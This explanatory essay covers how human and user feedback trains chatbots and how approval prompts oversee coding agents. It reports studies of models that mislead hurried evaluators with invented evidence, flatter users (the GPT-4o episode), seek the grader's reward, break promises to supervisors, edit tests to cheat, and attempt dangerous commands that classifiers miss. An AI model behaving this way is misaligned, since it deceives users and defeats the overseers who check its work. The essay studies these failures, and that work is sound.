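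Lenient ratings can be sincere. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower harm ratings, while people who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. A filter based on the ratio might therefore not remove many more people from one demographic group than from another, but it would still remove lenient raters far more often than strict ones, whatever their background. A chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would learn a stricter standard of harm, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole change to better data.

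Other filters, including those Fleisig and colleagues tested, also tend to remove people who disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering by inconsistency produces better reward models. They also suggest a milder option, giving unreliable raters less weight instead of excluding them.

Before doing either, a company could use self-consistency monitoring on the flagged raters, repeating some requests word for word. Large differences between a person's ratings on identical requests would be a much better reason to discount that person's ratings than a lenient average.

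## What models learn from hurried raters and users' quick approval

Careful raters can also mislead a reward model if they all overlook the same things. Raters can see tone, length and layout immediately, but checking a date or a line of code takes time. If most of them judge by what they can see quickly, their errors won't average out as random ones do, and the chatbot will learn to write answers that look good at a glance.

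### Confident wording hides errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early test of what raters overlook. One group of Prolific workers checked 900 texts, mostly by language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less.

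These raters were paying attention, since they gave lower scores to answers the researchers had taken from a different prompt more than 97% of the time. But they also found more factual errors in those answers, even though pairing an answer with the wrong prompt doesn't change whether its facts are correct. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the raters' first impressions influenced their other judgments.

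In a second experiment, the researchers secretly told the models to answer either cautiously or with great authority. They also checked some of the texts carefully themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The workers generally missed factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers were often shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

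Texts that seemed more assertive got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that a confident tone raises scores. The evidence that training makes the problem worse is even weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model with similar quality scores, but the two models differed in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

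A rater who misses a false date because the answer sounds confident hasn't skipped the work or gamed a measure. The attention check here tested whether an answer fitted its prompt, so raters could pass it and still miss the date. To catch these errors, a company would need golden questions in which the confident answer is wrong.

### What reward models overvalue

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether reward models overvalue five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write answers to 100 questions and then rewrite each answer to add the feature. Because rewriting can change a text in other ways, they had GPT-4o rewrite that version again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

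The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They measured *skew*, the share of pairs in which the model scores the answer with the added feature higher, and *miscalibration*, the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Miscalibration averaged 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, which is worse than chance.

The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose them nearly as often. The models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of the pairs, because the two groups chose flattery in different pairs. The chatbots that the team tested as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. A company that replaces hurried raters with an AI judge could therefore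 end up with a more flattering chatbot.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, the one with the list was the recorded winner 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, which seems too small to explain such a strong preference for it.

Part of the explanation may be that skew counts only which answer scores higher, not by how much. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 54.4% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. If the answers in each pair were otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.18 for jargon would decide every pair, so a small bias in the data can look overwhelming in the test. The small bias can still do harm, because training rewards a chatbot for adding jargon whenever doing so doesn't lower its reward in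 other ways.

To correct the reward models, the researchers made new training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, together with some ordinary comparisons. The correction had mixed effects:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with the human majority |
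|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |
| Average | −6.9 points (39.4% to 32.5%) |

The method teaches the model that an answer with the feature is always worse. This helps with vagueness, which people rarely want, but it overcorrects for lists because people often want them. The rise for flattery is a failure only if the human majority is right, and a developer may well want a chatbot that flatters people less than they want.

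The corrected models did about as well on RewardBench as before, which suggests that their general quality held up. But Bharadwaj and colleagues call RewardBench only a coarse measure of how useful a reward model will be in practice.

### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a chatbot on human feedback makes its wrong answers harder for people to catch when they have little time, as many commercial raters do.

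In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The team hired 35 evaluators through the freelance site Upwork and gave them three minutes to judge each answer. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

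In the other task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated the evaluators' shortcut and matched their verdicts better than full correctness did.

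For the passage questions, the team trained the model twice. One reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, and the other from people's judgements of this particular task. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
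|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' answers, but people approved of them more often. In the second row, the evaluators' verdicts on the trained models' answers were less accurate than random guessing.

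The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes for the passage questions in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The original model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended up defending the other, which was easy to spot. The trained model argued consistently and backed up wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but only the original model's failed the evaluator's first test.

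### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but had no way to check whether they were correct.

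A model that can't find the answer but is rewarded for sounding right can learn little except how to persuade. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated one of the two passage experiments with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned step by step. They gave the full passage to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, the opposite of the original result.

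However, some of their evidence doesn't fit their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original effect. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. The older model or its lack of step-by-step reasoning must therefore also have contributed to the effect. It is safer to conclude that the original result is fragile.

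Wen's team defended the set-up in a reply included in the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They wrote that many developers also have to shorten texts, and that the team had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long article. Their original paper hadn't mentioned this choice.

If one accepts the reply, the passage experiments are more about superficial completion than haste. A person with three minutes can at least search the passage for a name, while this reward model is like a rater who never opened it. Training on such ratings could plausibly produce a persuasive model. But a normal developer would let the chatbot itself read the passage, and honest answers may then be the easiest way to get a high reward.

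The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but they wrote in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The evidence is still modest because it comes from ten students and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Nobody has repeated the human evaluation for either task.

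The critics don't dispute that training on people's approval can create a reason to mislead them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows this happening when persuasion is the explicit goal. Researchers rewarded small Qwen3 models only for changing a receiver's belief. When the receiver was stubborn, the models went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The receiver's belief also shifted further, from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger model, so the training worked as designed. Ordinary raters are supposed to reward good answers, but when they have no time to check, they come close to rewarding persuasion.

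### Users who say goodbye with a heart

Chatbot users judge answers even faster than paid raters do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot partly to attract "love" reactions. It then said "bye!" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Users tended to give a love reaction at the end of a conversation that had gone well, so the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with love. The most heavily optimised version of the chat model said "Bye!" to a user who had only typed "ok", and kept saying it turn after turn. Users were sincerely happy with the conversation, but the training program credited the farewell. The researchers suggest that a developer could optimise for love reactions only among answers that also score highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together.

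### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a far larger scale, in a product with 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

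OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published within days of the update, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), identified several causes.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably added to the sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

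Two changes that are harmless on their own can do harm together. Suppose, in an invented example, that a frank answer scores 0.6 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but users' clicks favour the flattering answer by 0.8 points.

| Change | Calculation | Which answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks make up 30% of the reward | 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.18 | Frank |
| The main signal's preference falls to 0.3 | 0.3 | Frank |
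| Both | 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.03 | Flattering |

A developer who tested each change alone would see the frank answer win both times. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift came from the clicks. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's usual automated tests before the release generally showed good results. None of them measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

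That second result is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly on the same kind of clicks, so we would expect a model that had learned to put pleasing users ahead of honesty to do well on these tests. Testing a reward model on comparisons from the raters who supplied its training data has the same weakness.

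Experienced staff also talked to the model before the release, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the update because users had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

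The users whose clicks went into the training had done nothing wrong. Nobody was paying them or checking their work, so they had no measure to game. A thumbs-up meant that a user liked the answer at that moment, which was probably true, but not that anyone had verified it. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may sincerely enjoy an encouraging reply and find out only months later whether the advice was good. OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly.

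It promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even if the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing by staff counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to users who volunteer to try them and give direct feedback.
- Training will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

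The last promise is the hardest to keep, because long-term satisfaction takes months to measure, rather than the seconds needed to collect a click, and depends on much besides the chatbot. The rule about blocking releases is more practical, because it allows a few people's doubts to outweigh a favourable average. But those people need to know what to look for. OpenAI's testers could only say "slightly off" about a fault that became obvious within days of the public release.

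### Siding with the grader

The models described so far learned particular habits that raters or users happened to reward. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and give the details in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In their experiments, the grader is a program that scores computer code, not a person.

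Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that optimises for a high score behaves the same as one that optimises for helpfulness, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. The researchers therefore trained a copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader and users had different preferences. For example, the grader preferred one way of building a list in the programming language Python and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks.

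The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and users don't − how often it uses that style when users like it and the grader doesn't

If a model uses the style 70% of the time when told that the grader likes it and users don't, and 30% when told the reverse, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. Reversing the preferences matters because a helpful model told only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

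The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps between users, the leadership and the law changed comparatively little. The later versions were therefore responding more strongly to the grader in particular, rather than to every authority.

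Quotation marks and list styles are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can finish the job only by using it. The figures show how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
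|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises about as often before reading the documents, so it didn't learn this from them. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the late version again responded much more strongly than the early one.

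The transcripts include some blunt examples, though the researchers picked them for effect. When asked for a random odd number, one late version answered 4 after it came across stray text suggesting that a grader would reward even numbers.

### How far the o3 result goes

All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of programming tasks and mixed on the other two. OpenAI gives its models safety training before releasing them, so these figures don't apply to the version of o3 that the public used.

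The researchers checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified the grader-trained and leadership-trained models on all four sets of tasks, but the user-trained model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three. Højmark and colleagues think the training hadn't fully taken hold, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. But this result also means the method may overstate how strongly a model favours the grader in absolute terms. The comparison between early and late versions of o3 is more trustworthy, because any fixed bias in the documents would affect both.

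A further check used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. Rewarding one kind of cheating had made both models more sensitive to graders in general, even about coding style.

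The result matters for human feedback because a reward-seeking model would behave like a rater who can recognise golden questions. It would work less carefully when it expected a hurried check than when it expected a careful one. More training with the same checks might not help, since the model would already be passing them.

Whether training on human ratings produces this kind of model is still unknown. An automatic grader gives the same result for the same code every time, so what it rewards is easy to learn, while human raters disagree with each other and change their minds. But chatbots are usually trained against a reward model built from those ratings, which is much more consistent than the raters. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on the forum LessWrong, a member of the team said that the same method could be used to study sycophancy, but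 that the team had done little to explore this.

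## Approving a coding agent's actions in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before many actions. Answering takes a second, like clicking a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, but approving the wrong action can do immediate damage, such as deleting work that nobody has backed up.

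### What a prompt asks and what the log keeps

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code wants to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command "npm test" and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user has four options:

- Yes.
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands that start the same way.
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a classifier (here, an AI model that separates risky actions from safe ones) reviews actions instead of the user.
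- No.

Users can add a comment when they answer yes or no, but they don't have to give a reason or show that they understood the command. "Don't ask again" saves a rule for the whole project, so one click can allow many later commands.

Organisations can log their developers' decisions. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, each entry holds the time, the type of tool, "accept" or "reject", and whether the decision came from a click or an existing setting. The log includes the command only if the organisation turns on an extra option. An optional trace measures how long Claude Code waited for an answer, but neither record shows whether anyone read the command.

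### Why people click through

Users who repeatedly see similar approval prompts tend to stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. A user may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often while concentrating on something else. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so skimming them rarely has consequences.

Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval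 prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

Even someone who understands the command may lack the information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action. Uploading code to a repository is normal if the repository is private and a leak if it is public, but the command can look the same in both cases.

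*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

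These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey had quality problems. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, including 251 finished suspiciously fast. One discarded answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

Clicking yes without reading is superficial completion. Users do this even though they may lose their own files by approving a destructive command, so the usual explanation for careless raters, that they save effort at the buyer's expense, doesn't apply. These users have work to finish, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving more than growing trust.

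### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect overseer rejects those ten and approves 99%, while a careless one approves 100%. People also reject safe commands, for instance because the agent has misunderstood the task, and this makes the rate even less informative:

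| Overseer | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 of 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Spots every danger, sometimes redirects the agent | 10 of 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Misses every danger, sometimes redirects the agent | 0 of 10 | 30 | 97% |

The last two overseers have exactly the approval rate that Anthropic reported in August, but one stops every dangerous command and the other stops none.

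Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' response to plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that people object when they have something worth discussing. But a user may reject a plan just because another approach seems better, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users approve.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less attentive or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands. Saved rules also change which prompts users see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission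 prompts altogether.

To tell the overseers in the table apart, someone has to know which commands were dangerous. The simplest way to know is to plant dangerous commands, as companies plant golden questions among raters' ordinary tasks.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew the work as a coding study and used a test environment, not their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous.

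The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
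| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They would have stopped about 16 if they had caught these at the same rate as dangerous commands in general. They probably caught fewer because some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier.

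Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline may come from who was still being tested, because testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. This wouldn't be a concern if the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random and tested similar people at each position, but Anthropic doesn't describe how the position was chosen.

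If fatigue is the cause, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer overseeing 125 agent actions. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a floor of 20%. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about only 64% of actions. That 42% includes dangerous actions that ran without review.

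This result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, not from observing people. Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands even at the start, so showing them fewer prompts might have helped much less than it did in the simulation.

### Were the testers typical?

The test probably doesn't give a reliable catch rate for developers at work. The testers had little to lose because the files belonged to a test environment, so some may have recognised the danger in the command and decided that it didn't matter there. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to refuse. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than developers usually are.

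Because each tester got only one dangerous command, the test also can't show whether most testers had a small chance of noticing it or a careful minority would notice nearly every time. A company that wanted to train or replace its weakest reviewers would need to test each person repeatedly.

Still, the gap between people and the classifier is too wide for moderate flaws in the test to explain. Even if real developers were three times as attentive as the testers, they would stop only about 41% of such commands.

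Anthropic's other comparison is weaker. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier projects. The percentages also depend on which sessions get flagged. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

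### What the classifier misses

The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier let through 11% of the planted commands. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted during employees' work, and it let through a larger share, 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

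In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily approved overwriting the project's history. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they may have tested for this error less.

Results on the 52 cases may also overstate how well the classifier works. Anthropic used these cases to tune the classifier's first stage, a quick filter that selects actions for closer review. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

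Some actions never reach the classifier. In the March design, Claude could edit files inside the project without review, on the grounds that users can inspect and undo the changes through version control. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic did, particularly because of unmonitored file edits.

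Anthropic had a commercial interest in a good result. It published the test with planted commands to explain why auto mode would become the default on several plans from 14 August. Auto mode lets Claude work for longer without stopping, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how easy they were to spot or how closely they resembled the classifier's rules.

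The company has also published unflattering results. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and in August it still recommended personally reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems. The evidence supports replacing reflexive approval with the classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better than a careful expert, because the test didn't include experts with enough time and a reason to care.

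### Are approvals used as training data?

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company may train models on Claude Code sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user allows it, but by default it doesn't train generative models on code or prompts from business customers. *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the training data may include the entire conversation. Neither document mentions approvals or rejections, so it is unknown whether Anthropic uses them as a training signal.

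Employees' rejections have at least influenced the classifier, since some of the 52 test cases came from them. That is different from training Claude to propose actions that people approve. Even unlabeled session data could reveal whether a person approved a command, because only approved commands are followed by their output.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a feedback loop that they have not observed but think could arise if a developer treated approvals as evidence of good work. A tired overseer accepts fluent explanations and plans that are easy to skim. Training would then favour such explanations and plans, which would make the next overseer even less likely to look closely.

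If users approved 86% of dangerous commands, as participants in Anthropic's test did, a training program that counted approval as success would reward Claude for most of the dangerous commands it proposed. The harm would depend on how often Claude proposed them and on what other signals the developer used.

### Better measures of review, and their costs

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements in which a person officially reviews the system but can't exercise independent judgement, for example because they lack time, evidence or authority. The paper recommends testing whether reviewers can do the job.

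Seeded errors are the most direct test of a reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses one, the organisation could respond with a break, a change of task or more training. But a fair test of one person takes many prompts. Someone who catches 90% of dangerous commands will catch at least eight out of ten planted ones 93% of the time, while someone who catches half will do so only 5% of the time. Planting ten commands at a rate of one per hundred prompts takes 1,000 prompts per person. The planted commands also add to the reviewer's load, and they have to be harmless if approved. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) warns that test sets need to stay confidential and change regularly, for the same reason that golden questions do.

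Review time is easier to collect. Two seconds is enough to review "npm test" but not a ten-line script that deletes files. An organisation could check whether reviewers take longer over complicated actions, and whether their times fall while their approval rate stays the same. But review times, like raters' timers, are easy to fake. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

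A third proposal is for people to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice. This makes them less likely to adopt its answer without thinking, and it shows how often they disagree with it. The method suits a reviewer deciding whether a change to the login code is safe, because the system can withhold its verdict until the reviewer has written one. It works badly for permission prompts, because the proposed command is itself the machine's advice. Users could say in advance which actions they would allow, but writing a judgement before each of several hundred commands would take far too long.

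These drawbacks are a reason to ask for fewer approvals. Ghanem hypothesises that when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards catches more errors than approving each one beforehand. Nobody has tested this directly, but Anthropic's figures help show when it might be true. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A reviewer who stops 17% of them, like the testers early in a session, will stop 1.7 on average, and a tired reviewer who stops 5% will stop 0.5. Someone who instead carefully examines a random 100 commands afterwards and recognises 90% of the dangerous ones will find 0.9 on average, which is more than the tired reviewer stops but fewer than the fresher one does.

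Sampling also catches dangerous commands only after they have run, so Ghanem would limit this approach mainly to actions that can be undone or reliably checked by other means. A person would still have to approve each high-stakes action that can't be undone, with enough time and information to judge it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary coding assistant is unlikely to count as one. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported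 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A log of approvals would show that someone could have rejected the output, but not that they understood it or would have noticed a dangerous one, so it wouldn't show that an organisation had met the oversight requirement. Results from tests with deliberately planted errors, together with evidence that overseers had the time and authority to intervene, would be much more convincing.
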